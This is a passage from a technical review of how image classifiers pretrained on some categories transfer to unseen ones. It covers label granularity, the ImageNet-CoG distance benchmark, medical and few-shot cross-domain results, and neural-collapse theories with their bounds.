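Ridnik and colleagues found, in contrast, that training on more categories helps small networks too. They trained five networks of different sizes on their cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, which has 11,221 categories. Each network did better on all six comparison tasks than the same design trained on ImageNet-1K. Even MobileNetV3, which has 4.2 million weights and is small enough to run on a phone, improved from 62.4% to 65.0% on iNaturalist.

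But their method changed more than the data. It trained each network on labels at every level of WordNet at once, and also to match the outputs of a teacher network. For TResNet-M, a medium-sized network, their results allow a comparison with ordinary training on one label per image:

| Fine-tuned on | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K, ordinary labels | ImageNet-21K, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist species | 70.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
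| CIFAR-100 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| Food-251 (kinds of food) | 75.1 | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Pascal VOC (objects present, mAP) | 85.8 | 88.1 | 89.8 |

With ordinary labels, training on ten times as many photographs and eleven times as many categories added between 0 and 2.3 points. The training method accounts for much of the rest of the reported gain. For a network of this size, the result is closer to that of Huh and colleagues than the headline figures suggest.

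### Same photographs, finer labels

Moving to ImageNet-21K changes the labels, the kinds of object and the number of photographs all at once. To isolate the effect of the labels, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) repeated Huh's merging experiment at a larger scale in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*. They repeatedly trained a vision transformer, a newer, patch-based network, on all the ImageNet-21K photographs, each time replacing the labels with broader ones from higher up the WordNet tree. They then fine-tuned the network on ImageNet-1K.

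| Number of labels on the ImageNet-21K photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K (%) |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51 |
| 5,995 | 81.28 |
| 2,281 | 80.26 |
| 519 | 77.53 |
| 160 | 75.53 |
| 38 | 72.75 |
| Trained on ImageNet-1K only | 77.91 |

Training on about eleven times as many photographs with 519 labels brought no improvement over training on ImageNet-1K alone. The extra photographs helped only when their labels were more detailed.

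The effects here are similar in size to those Huh and colleagues found, although the conclusions seem to conflict. Here, cutting the labels roughly tenfold, from 21,843 to 2,281, lowered performance by 2.3 points, and a further fourteenfold cut lowered it by 4.7. In Huh and colleagues' work, AlexNet lost 2.8 and 3.5 points from an eightfold cut. The measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but the disagreement is largely about whether a three-point loss is small.

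This result is imperfect evidence about unseen categories because the network with the finest labels had already been trained to name ImageNet-1K's categories. Merging labels removed that training, which probably explains some of the five-point difference between 21,843 labels and 519.

Hong and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a second experiment on iNaturalist. The final task was always to sort organisms into the 11 broadest groups, and only the labels used in the first round of training changed, from those groups down to finer biological ones. Error fell as the labels got finer, then rose when they became too fine. It was very high when every photograph had its own label, and highest with random labels. Labels made by automatically clustering similar photographs worked better when each cluster stayed within one of the 11 groups. Finer labels therefore help only when they follow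 differences that matter for the new task.

Hong and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Take a classifier for cats and dogs. Some features, such as ear shape, are common to nearly all cats. Others, such as a particular coat, belong to one breed. In the model, an image is a set of patches, and each patch that shows something useful has the form

$$x_p = \alpha_p v + \zeta_p$$

where $\alpha_p$ is close to 1, $\zeta_p$ is random noise, and $v$ is either the feature common to the whole class or the feature of one breed. An easy image has both kinds of patch. A hard image, such as a close-up of fur, has lost the common feature and has faint traces of the wrong class's feature instead.

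Suppose the network trains on easy images labelled only "cat" or "dog". The common feature, such as ear shape, appears in every cat picture, while each breed's feature appears in a small fraction of them. The network learns the common feature first and can then classify nearly all the training images correctly, so it has little pressure to learn the breed features. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network, the error on easy test images goes to zero as the patches' dimension grows, but the error on hard images stays above a fixed level for any practical training time. With breed labels, ear shape is no longer enough, because all the cat breeds share it. The network has to learn the breed features, and then its error goes to zero on hard images too.

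The proof in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the pretraining and new images come from practically the same distribution, that the labels have no errors, and that the new task is a coarser version of the old one. It therefore covers unusual photographs of familiar animals. It would extend to unseen categories only if recognizing them depended on the same rare features, which is plausible for a new breed of cat but much less so for a new kind of bridge.

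*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) points the other way, on a different measure. Mehta and Bonner trained networks from scratch on ImageNet's photographs with between 2 and 64 labels, which they made by splitting the images along the main directions in which another network's features vary. They then compared which images the networks and primate visual cortex represent as similar. Networks trained with as few as eight labels matched visual cortex as well as or better than networks trained with 1,000, and they matched human judgments of similarity clearly better. This held across four network designs, and eight handmade labels (natural or artificial, large or small, indoor or outdoor) gave broadly similar results. Networks trained on labels based on raw pixel values did worse than untrained networks, so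 the content of the labels again mattered as well as their number.

Mehta and Bonner did not measure accuracy on new categories, and they acknowledge that fine-grained recognition "clearly requires learning beyond" a few broad distinctions. Their finding is compatible with Hong's, because a network can arrange animals, food and vehicles much as people do and still lack the features that distinguish one finch from another.

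### Finding new categories without labels

Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025), in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, varied the number of known categories directly, in a setting where the new categories have no labels at all. Most of their tests use dSprites, a synthetic collection of simple shapes that differ in position, size and angle. A "category" here is a value of one property, so all the shapes at one horizontal position might form a category. Each test had four steps:

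1. Start from a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, already trained on ImageNet.
2. Fine-tune it on between 2 and 12 known categories.
3. Take its features for unlabelled images from 2 to 12 new categories, and sort them into groups with k-means, an algorithm that gathers vectors around a chosen number of centres. The algorithm is told the correct number of new categories.
4. Name each group after the true category most common in it, and count how many images land in the right one.

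Accuracy on new categories rose with the number of known categories. In one test, the categories were horizontal positions, and the new ones lay outside the range of the known ones. A network trained on two positions separated four new ones with 27% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. After training on twelve, it reached 70%.

Accuracy rose most with each added category when there were few, then levelled off. Sarkar and colleagues interpret this as a saturation point beyond which labelling more categories is not worthwhile. In some tests, though, accuracy levelled off because it was already close to perfect. When the new categories lay beyond the known ones, it levelled off at a lower value, which is better evidence for their interpretation. In the hardest tests, where shapes changed gradually from square to circle, accuracy stayed low and they saw no plateau. A larger network, ResNet-50,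 did not do consistently better.

On photographs of 200 bird species, training on more species generally helped as well, but it made no consistent difference whether the new species came from the same families as the training species.

These curves are limited evidence about general features because the network had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and fine-tuning it on two positions of a shape may have damaged features it already had. Without a score for the ImageNet network before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of the rise with more categories comes from new learning and how much from less damage.

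*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) avoids that problem by also training networks from scratch, on four synthetic datasets. The networks had to recognise new combinations of familiar properties, such as a known shape in a colour it never had in training. Training on more shapes and colours improved recognition, even when each one appeared in the same number of training combinations. But the total number of combinations still grew with the number of shapes, so variety and quantity rose together here as well.

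### How much each change matters

For a network trained on labels, going from a handful of categories to around a hundred makes a large difference. After that, each tenfold increase seems to add a few points, with no sharp ceiling up to about 20,000 categories. Finer labels bring most of that gain when the new task needs fine distinctions, but they can hurt if they separate images by differences that don't matter for the task.

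The effect of the range of things pictured is harder to judge, because none of these experiments widened that range while keeping the numbers of labels and photographs fixed. The contrast between flowers and pets suggests that the range matters a great deal when the new categories fall outside it, and hardly at all when they fall within it. DINOv3, which was trained without category labels, gives some support, since curating its training images helped far more with identifying species than with ImageNet. Which kinds of things are pictured may also matter, apart from how many there are. This is the idea behind ecoset, an image collection built around the categories that matter most to people.

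The number of photographs has the most consistent effect on performance. Performance fell in every comparison that cut the number substantially, and rose when Kolesnikov and colleagues moved to JFT-300M, which has more photographs but fewer categories than ImageNet-21K. For someone with a fixed labelling budget, a few hundred reasonably varied categories with plenty of images each is a safe choice. The main reason to add more categories is that the new task involves things unlike any of them.

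## How much does transfer fall when the new categories are unlike the trained ones?

For ordinary photographs, accuracy drops fairly steadily as the new categories get further from the trained ones, but much of it remains even for the most distant ones. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, correctly classifies 76% of images from the 1,000 ImageNet-1K categories it trained on. With the same frozen features and a new linear readout, it gets 68% on 1,000 close unseen categories and 52% on 1,000 distant ones, where guessing would get 0.1%. The effect of category distance is less clear for medical scans, satellite pictures and microscope images, because nearly every test changes the kind of picture along with the categories.

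### A scale of distance

The ImageNet figures come from Sariyildiz and colleagues, who named their benchmark ImageNet-CoG, for "concept generalization". Earlier experiments had compared only a couple of distances, such as random halves of ImageNet against a split between man-made and natural things. ImageNet-CoG has five, all drawn from ImageNet-21K, so the source of the photographs and the labelling method stay the same. Its makers built it in four steps:

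1. Start with the 5,146 eligible unseen categories. Besides leaving out ancestors of the seen categories, kinds of person and categories with few images, the makers had rejected 70 by hand as offensive or too vague (such as "orphan", meaning a young animal without a mother).
2. Score each eligible category by its similarity to each of the 1,000 seen ones, and keep only the highest score.
3. Sort the categories from most to least similar.
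4. Cut the sorted list into five levels of 1,000 categories, with small gaps between them. Each level has about 1.1 million training images, close to ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million.

The similarity score, which Dekang Lin proposed in 1998, uses the WordNet tree. It treats two categories as alike if the narrowest heading that contains them both, their lowest common ancestor, is a specific one like "feline" and not a broad one like "animal". Let $p(c)$ be the share of all categories in the tree that fall under heading $c$, counting $c$ itself. The information content of $c$ is then

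$$IC(c) = -\log p(c)$$

which is large for narrow headings and zero for the root of the tree, since the root covers everything. With $a$ as the lowest common ancestor of $c_1$ and $c_2$, the Lin similarity is

$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2 \times IC(a)}{IC(c_1) + IC(c_2)}$$

In a tree of 20,000 categories, a category with no subcategories makes up 1/20,000 of the tree, so its information content is log 20,000, or 9.90. If the lowest common ancestor of two such categories covers 200 categories, the ancestor's information content is log 100, or 4.61, and the similarity between the two is 2 × 4.61 / (9.90 + 9.90) = 0.47. The similarity would be 0.70 if the ancestor covered only 20 categories, and 0 if the two shared only the root.

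An unseen category's level depends only on its highest score, so one close relative among the 1,000 seen categories is enough to put it in a near level, even if it is unlike the other 999. The score also depends on counts of entries in a database of words, not on what things look like, so two species listed directly under a heading with 200 entries score 0.47 even if they look almost identical.

### Accuracy across the five levels

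Sariyildiz and colleagues ran 31 published networks through the benchmark. These are seven of them (percentages correct):

| Network and training | Seen categories | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 75.8 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 (deeper), labels | 78.1 | 69.3 | 60.5 | 52.8 |
| ResNet-50, labels and CutMix | 78.3 | 64.8 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S (small transformer), labels | 79.6 | 69.0 | 59.1 | 51.5 |
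| DeiT-B distilled (large transformer), labels | 84.2 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (DINO) | 74.8 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 57.6 |
| ResNet-50, web images and text (CLIP) | 73.4 | 69.8 | 63.5 | 56.7 |

Thirty of the 31 networks lost accuracy at every step outward. The exception was CLIP, which did half a point better on level 4 than on level 3. This isn't very surprising, since CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet-1K specifically, and distance from ImageNet-1K may not match distance from its own training images. The size of the loss also varied between steps. ResNet-50 lost 7.9 points between the seen categories and level 1, 0.9 between levels 3 and 4, and 6.1 between levels 4 and 5.

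Some methods raise a network's score on ImageNet but not on new categories. MixUp blends pairs of training photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one photograph into another and mixes the labels to match. Networks trained with these two methods or two related ones scored 1.5 to 2.8 points above plain ResNet-50 on the seen categories. All four scored below it on level 1, and they were 4.1 to 6.2 points behind on level 5, where CutMix ranked last of the 31 networks.

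Small vision transformers lost their lead less sharply. The three with about as many weights as ResNet-50 beat it by 3.8 to 5.5 points on the seen categories. On level 5, two were 0.5 and 0.1 points behind it, and the third, which was also trained to imitate another network, was only 0.8 points ahead. The much larger DeiT-B, also trained by imitation, was still 5.5 points ahead on that level.

Self-supervised networks, by contrast, gained on the label-trained ResNet-50 as the categories became less like the trained ones. All ten scored below it on the seen categories, but six were ahead by level 1 and eight by level 5. The best of them, DINO, matched DeiT-B on level 5 with little more than a quarter of the weights. Self-supervised networks may have gained partly because training without labels puts less pressure on a network to discard differences that aren't needed to tell the 1,000 trained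 categories apart.

A readout also needs more labelled images when the new categories are farther from the trained ones. With 16 images per category, a readout on ResNet-50 reached 71.0% on the seen categories, nearly all of its final accuracy. On level 5 it reached 33.8%, about two-thirds of what it got with all the images. Going from 128 images per category to the full set, which has at least 732, added 7.6 points on level 5 but only 1.2 on the seen categories. This comparison favours the seen categories, because the network had already trained on all their labelled images.

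Four of the 31 networks were trained on extra web images, up to about a thousand times as many as ImageNet-1K contains. They did well at every level, but Sariyildiz and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the rest, because nobody knows whether the extra images include the "unseen" categories. The warning applies even more to current models such as DINOv3, which trained on the full ImageNet. ImageNet-CoG reliably tests transfer to unseen categories only for networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, which is one reason its findings still come mostly from networks of 2021 and earlier.

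### Distance or difficulty?

Scores could fall at more distant levels simply because the categories there are harder. To test this, Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 separately on each level and compared the result with the readout on frozen features. If the levels differed only in difficulty, both scores should fall together. Instead, the frozen features fell further behind at the more distant levels, so at least part of the drop comes from the features. The test is imperfect because the fine-tuned networks also started from ImageNet-1K weights and may have inherited some of the same gaps.

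The size of the drop also depends on how similarity is measured. Sariyildiz and colleagues re-sorted the same 5,000 categories by the similarity of their names and definitions, using word statistics from Wikipedia instead of the WordNet tree. ResNet-50 did noticeably better on levels 3 to 5 of this version. They interpret this as evidence that WordNet captures similarity better, but that reasoning is nearly circular. Lin similarity, the WordNet-based measure, may also happen to group categories that are hard to tell apart. The downward trend is solid, but the 24-point drop from the seen categories to level 5 is specific to Lin similarity.

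Unlabelled objects in the background seem to matter less. The team applied readouts for the seen categories to images of unseen ones, and vice versa, then examined the roughly 2.7% of images that matched with over 99% confidence. Several did show an unseen kind of object that appeared unlabelled in the training photographs, but too few to explain drops of this size.

### Pictures collected for a purpose

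ImageNet's photographs came from web searches, as did the pictures in all 12 datasets that Kornblith and two colleagues used in 2019 to show that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also transfer better. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt repeated the comparison on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical work. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. For the networks above 70%, they measured how many points a network gains on the new task for each extra point on ImageNet.

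| Task | Categories | Points gained per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 15 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in pictures of skin | 2 | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 5 | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retina photographs | 5 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 0.00 |

On four of the six datasets, a decade of better ImageNet networks barely improved results. Every network above 60% on ImageNet already classified over 98.5% of the satellite images correctly, which left little room for improvement. The retina task had more room. The best competition entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades, while Fang and colleagues' networks reached 0.896 after they added extra data, larger images and more varied distortions of the training pictures. Using a deeper network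 did not help. The small number of categories doesn't explain the result, since the team found the usual strong link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories.

Resemblance to ImageNet is a poor guide to which tasks benefit from better ImageNet networks. These networks hardly helped with cassava leaves, even though the images are ordinary colour photographs. They helped most with protein images, which look nothing like web photographs, perhaps because accuracy was low and larger networks had more room to improve it. Fang and colleagues also measured the statistical distance between ImageNet and each dataset, and found that the six practical datasets were further away than the 12 taken from the web. They suspect that a large enough network trained on enough web images will do well on any test set taken from the web, because the test set resembles the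 training data. That would not guarantee good results on pictures that never went online.

Their results show that a better ImageNet score is no longer a sign of better transfer on such pictures. They fine-tuned every network, so the results don't show how much frozen features lose. Stevens (2025) found a similar pattern with frozen features in *BioBench*, which evaluated 46 trained vision transformers on nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images, from drone video to micrographs and museum specimens. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in performance across these tasks, and it misranked 30% of the networks that scored above 75% on ImageNet.

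### Retinas and chest X-rays

By 2019, researchers in many medical specialties were starting their networks from ImageNet weights almost by default, even though medical images are quite unlike ImageNet photographs. An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, whereas a doctor looks for tiny red dots in a retina photograph or faint white patches in a chest X-ray. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained several network designs on about 250,000 retina photographs and 223,000 chest X-rays. They trained each design twice on each task, once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones.

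The scores are AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. On retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 96.7% when training started from ImageNet weights and 96.4% when it started from random ones. On X-rays, starting from ImageNet weights helped with some conditions and hurt with others. A network with a twentieth as many weights as ResNet-50 scored 95.8% on retinal images from either start, although it was far worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

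The ImageNet weights mattered more when labelled images were scarce:

| Retina images used for training | ResNet-50, ImageNet start | ResNet-50, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 94.6 | 92.2 |
| 10,000 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| 50,000 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| 100,000 | 96.0 | 95.9 |

Even with only 5,000 training images, two smaller networks gained just 0.1 and 0.3 points from pretraining on ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues conclude that pretraining mostly helps networks that are too big for the data.

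Looking inside the networks, the researchers found that feature reuse was mostly confined to the lowest two stages. When they replaced the first layer with edge detectors generated from a formula, the network trained just as fast as it did with the ImageNet-trained first layer. They also tried random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the ImageNet-trained weights. These random weights contain no learned features, yet training still sped up considerably. So some of the benefit credited to learned features comes from starting with weights of a sensible size.

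ImageNet features can still help with medical images. When Raghu and colleagues froze the lower layers, ImageNet features did much better than random ones on retinas and somewhat better on most of the X-ray conditions. With 5,000 labelled images, though, fine-tuning beat frozen features. Retina scores around 96% also leave little room for any method to show an advantage.

### A few images of a distant kind

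Few-shot learning is meant for cases such as rare diseases, for which hospitals don't have 200,000 images. In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) gave networks trained on ImageNet photographs a few labelled images from four very different collections. They ordered the collections by whether the pictures have perspective, show natural scenes and are in colour. The accuracies below come from *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020), which used five labelled images per category. The benchmark's usual task is to choose among five categories, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

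| Collection | Perspective | Natural scenes | Colour | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | yes | yes | yes | 96.1 |
| Satellite images | no | yes | yes | 87.1 |
| Skin lesions | no | no | yes | 53.0 |
| Chest X-rays | no | no | no | 26.8 |

Guo and colleagues found the same order across all the methods they tried. Specialised meta-learning methods scored 12.8 points lower than plain fine-tuning on average, and in some cases lower than a network with random weights. Other researchers adopted the benchmark, and the 2026 paper *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* still uses its four collections.

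The tasks differ in difficulty whatever the network trained on, so the last column doesn't measure only how transfer falls with distance. Guo and colleagues point out that people also struggle to learn diagnosis in dermatology and radiology. Networks with plenty of labels show a similar pattern. Fang and colleagues' networks classified nearly all satellite images correctly after training on about 21,600, while Raghu and colleagues' networks, trained on ten times as many chest X-rays, had AUCs between about 74% and 90%. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, so the comparison is rough. Still, the difficulty of chest X-rays probably explains much of the 26.8% X-ray score from 25 labelled pictures.

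The two medical studies also seem to disagree about which layers change most in fine-tuning. The supplement to *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* reports that the first layer changed most, for every collection and every number of images. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers changed least. Network size may explain the difference. The few-shot benchmark uses ResNet-10, a small network, and Raghu and colleagues found that small networks move much further from their starting weights than large ones, and even lose some of their ImageNet edge detectors. The two studies also measured change differently. Raghu and colleagues compared the layers' responses to images, which can stay similar even when the weights change quite a bit.

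### New categories or new kinds of picture?

A change of category and a change of picture are different problems for a network. In the first, the features may lack a distinction that the new categories need. In the second, even a familiar object may produce unfamiliar responses, because the lighting, angle or imaging method has changed. Few tests separate the two:

| Test | Are the categories new? | Is the kind of picture new? |
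|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-CoG | yes | no |
| Office (mugs and scissors, new camera) | no | yes |
| Camera traps | partly, since ImageNet has many animals | yes |
| Cassava and crop diseases | yes | only somewhat |
| Satellite, skin, retina, X-ray and microscope images | yes | yes |

The confusion is part of the field's definition. *Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Recognition* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) describes cross-domain few-shot learning as the case where the old and new tasks may differ in both domain and labels. Guo and colleagues' formal version requires both to differ. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) adds that none of the four collections involves objects. A network trained to name objects therefore faces a third change, in the kind of question it must answer, such as what condition a leaf is in or how a piece of land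 is used.

The two cleanest tests suggest that a change of categories or a change of image source can substantially reduce transfer on its own. In ImageNet-CoG, ResNet-50 lost 24 points when only the categories changed. In the Office test, a readout on *DeCAF*'s frozen features did 39 points worse on webcam photographs when its labelled examples came from Amazon product pages instead of an SLR camera. These two drops don't show which change is worse, because the Office readout had no labelled webcam photographs to learn from, whereas ImageNet-CoG supplies hundreds of labelled images for every new category.

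Distant tasks often also require finer distinctions, which complicates the comparison further. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures, using 1.86 million questions on 217,000 images of living things. The models handled broad biological groups well but failed on fine distinctions, and larger models improved mostly on the broad groups that smaller ones already knew. These models learned from web images, which include plenty of animals and plants, so a lack of living things in training can't be the main problem. They probably lack examples labelled or captioned by species, or features that separate closely related species. DINOv2 may have done so poorly at telling insects apart for the same reason, since it had probably seen many insects but nothing in its training required it to distinguish species.

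## Why would learning some categories help with others?

Learning some categories helps with others when the new categories differ from one another in the same ways as the trained ones. A network that tells huskies from beagles by ear shape and coat length has features that can also tell many cats apart. This does not explain why training on labels should produce such reusable features, or how much the number of trained categories matters. The two main mathematical explanations differ on the effect of that number, and both depend on assumptions that real networks and tasks only partly meet.

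### Shared parts and shared nuisances

Different kinds of object share parts and shapes. Bicycles, prams and wheelchairs all have spoked wheels, so a wheel detector learned for one is useful for the others. Sharing features also means that a network needs fewer of them, since ten yes-or-no properties are enough to give each of 1,024 categories a different combination.

Photographs vary in ways unrelated to the object's category, such as pose, size and lighting. Researchers call this nuisance variation. A network has to give a mug the same label from above and from the side, so it must learn to ignore viewpoint. Viewpoint changes pictures of teapots in much the same way, so a network that has learned to ignore it for mugs should need little extra training for teapots.

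This is plausible, but training does not force a network to share features across categories. A layer with 4,096 features has room for a separate detector for each of 1,000 categories. Training on labels also favours detecting a property only if it helps separate the trained categories.

Explanations in words are also easy to adjust after the fact. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, recount that researchers in 2005 credited transfer in convolutional networks to their robustness to geometric distortions. When transformers, which have less of that robustness built in, also transferred well, later researchers credited their lack of such constraints. A mathematical theory at least needs explicit assumptions, so people can check where they hold.

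### Neural collapse

One such theory starts from a regularity in how networks arrange the categories they train on. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks classified practically all their training images correctly, and measured the feature vectors in the layer before the classifier. Four things happened together:

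1. The feature vectors of all training images in a class moved towards one point, the class mean, so the variation within a class shrank towards zero.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. Each class's row of weights in the classifier came to point in the same direction as its class mean.
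4. The classifier's decision therefore became the same as choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

In neural collapse with $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so the means are almost exactly at right angles.

Neural collapse doesn't fit well with the idea of shared parts. In a fully collapsed network, the last layer places a tabby as far from a tiger cat as from a fire engine, so the similarity between the two cats is lost. Real networks don't collapse completely, and their earlier layers keep more of the resemblance. But the conflict means that tight clusters and shared factors are separate explanations, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

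### Categories as a sample from a population

*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) uses collapse to explain transfer. It treats categories as random samples from a population, as statistics usually treats images. A classifier that fits enough randomly chosen photographs of cats will usually work on new photographs of cats. Likewise, a network that forms tight clusters for enough randomly chosen categories should form tight clusters for new categories from the same population. On this view, ImageNet-1K provides 1.28 million data points for generalizing to new images, but only 1,000 for generalizing to new categories.

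They measure tightness with the class-distance normalised variance. For two categories $A$ and $B$ it is

$$V(A,B) = \frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}{2\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_A$ is the mean feature vector of category $A$ and $\text{Var}(A)$ is the average squared distance of its feature vectors from that mean. If both categories have a variance of 1 and their means are 10 apart, $V$ is 2/200, or 0.01. If the means are only 1 apart, $V$ is 1 and the clusters probably overlap. Full collapse makes $V$ zero for every pair of trained categories.

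The argument has three steps:

1. If $V$ is small on the training images of two trained categories, it is also small on new images of them. The gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of images per category.
2. If $V$ is small on average across $l$ trained categories, it is small on average for pairs of new categories. Leaving out logarithms, the bound has the form

$$\text{average } V_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \text{average } V_{\text{trained}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{l}}$$

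3. If $V$ is small for the new categories, a few labelled images are enough to recognise them. With $k$ new categories and $n$ labelled images of each, a classifier that picks the nearest mean has an average error of at most $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$.

The second step matters most for unseen categories, and it needs two strong assumptions. The first is that trained and new categories are random draws from the same population. The second is that the network keeps the means of any two categories in that population, including untrained ones, at least some fixed distance apart. The value of $c$ grows quickly as that distance shrinks.

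### Where the assumptions fail

Yosinski and colleagues' random halves of ImageNet come close to meeting the first assumption, because both were drawn from one list. Their split between man-made and natural categories doesn't meet it, and reduced accuracy about three times as much. The theorem has no term for how far the new categories are from the trained ones, so it can't predict the steady decline across the five levels of ImageNet-CoG. Practical tasks are even further from random draws, because people choose them for a reason. For example, a hospital wants to classify chest X-rays whether or not they resemble anything in ImageNet.

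ImageNet-1K isn't a random sample of categories. Its many dog breeds provide much less information about categories in general than the same number of independently drawn categories would.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) showed in a follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, that the second assumption fails even in principle. If the population contains infinitely many categories and the feature vectors stay within a bounded region, some means must be arbitrarily close together. The average $V$ can then be infinite even when the classifier makes very few mistakes.

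Their repaired theorem bounds the error on new categories directly. It needs a minimum distance only between the means of the trained categories, called $\Lambda$, which anyone can measure. With $m$ training images per trained category, and logarithms left out, it has the form

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; (k-1)\left[\,C\,\bar V_{\text{trained}} + \frac{R}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\right)\right]$$

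where $\bar V_{\text{trained}}$ is the average over pairs of trained categories and $R$ grows with the size of the network's weights and with its depth. The new categories must still come from the same population as the trained ones. The $n^2$ makes the bound worse as labelled images are added, which is the opposite of what happens in practice. Galanti and colleagues put it down to their method of proof.

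They also say that their bounds are loose. With the constants from the proof, a network with 256 features choosing between just two new categories would have to train on billions of categories before the $1/\sqrt{l}$ term alone fell below 100% error. The theorem is best taken as a proof that this kind of transfer is possible, because it can't predict the accuracy of any real network.

### What happened when they varied the number of categories

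The experiments in both papers trained networks on 5 to 60 randomly chosen categories from miniImageNet and similar benchmarks. They tested each network's frozen features by few-shot learning on five new categories at a time, averaging over 100 tasks and 20 training runs. Training on more categories made $V$ larger for the trained categories, since there were more of them to separate, but smaller for the new ones. It also consistently raised accuracy on the new categories.

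The theory predicts a change in this direction. But each category had the same number of photographs, so the networks trained on 60 categories also trained on about twelve times as many photographs as those trained on five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of variety and quantity any better than the earlier ones could.

The size of $V$ is a bigger problem for the theory, because it levelled off above 1 on new categories. Putting $V = 1$ into the third step, with five categories and five labelled images each, gives a maximum error of 16 × 4 × 1 × 1.2, or 7,680%. The actual error on miniImageNet was about 28%. So networks can recognise new categories quite well with clusters much looser than the theory requires.

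Tight clustering of the trained categories also does not reliably predict accuracy on new ones. With 64 training categories, accuracy on the new categories peaked partway through training, at about the point where their $V$ was lowest. Their $V$ then rose slightly and accuracy fell as the network began to overfit the trained categories. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data coincided with worse transfer.

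### Only some of the spread matters

A 2026 result explains how accuracy can be good while $V$ is large. $V$ adds up the variation in every direction, but most directions have no bearing on which of two categories an image belongs to. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, count only the variation along the line that joins the two means. They divide the variance of category $A$ along that line by the squared distance between the means:

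$$\tilde V = \frac{\text{variance of } A \text{ along the line}}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}$$

A nearest-mean classifier misclassifies an image only when the image's feature vector lies more than halfway from its own category's mean towards the other mean. Variation perpendicular to the line between the two means can't cause this. With accurate estimates of the means, the classifier's error for two categories is at most $4\tilde V$.

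Suppose a network has 256 features, and two categories have means 1 apart and a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The total variance over all 256 directions is $V = 2.56$, which is large compared with the distance between the means. But the variance along the line between the means is only $\tilde V = 0.01$, so the error is at most 4%. The variance in the other 255 directions matters only when there are few labelled images, because the estimated means are then inaccurate.

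When Luthra and colleagues trained four kinds of self-supervised network on miniImageNet, $\tilde V$ fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.12, while the older measure fell only modestly. They also tested their error bound on publicly released networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, using pairs of miniImageNet categories. With a moderate number of labelled images, the bound fell below 50%, the error from guessing, while an earlier bound of the same type did not. But these networks had almost certainly seen the tested kinds of object during training. The result explains why a given set of features works with few labels, but not why training on some categories should produce good features for others.

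### Shared factors as separate directions

The same paper makes the shared-factors idea precise. Suppose the same images can be labelled in two unrelated ways, such as by colour and shape. If the direction that separates red from blue overlapped with the one that separates squares from circles, then changing an image's shape would also move it along the colour direction. The red images would spread out along that direction, which would raise $\tilde V$ for colour. So if $\tilde V$ is small for both labellings, the two directions must be nearly at right angles.

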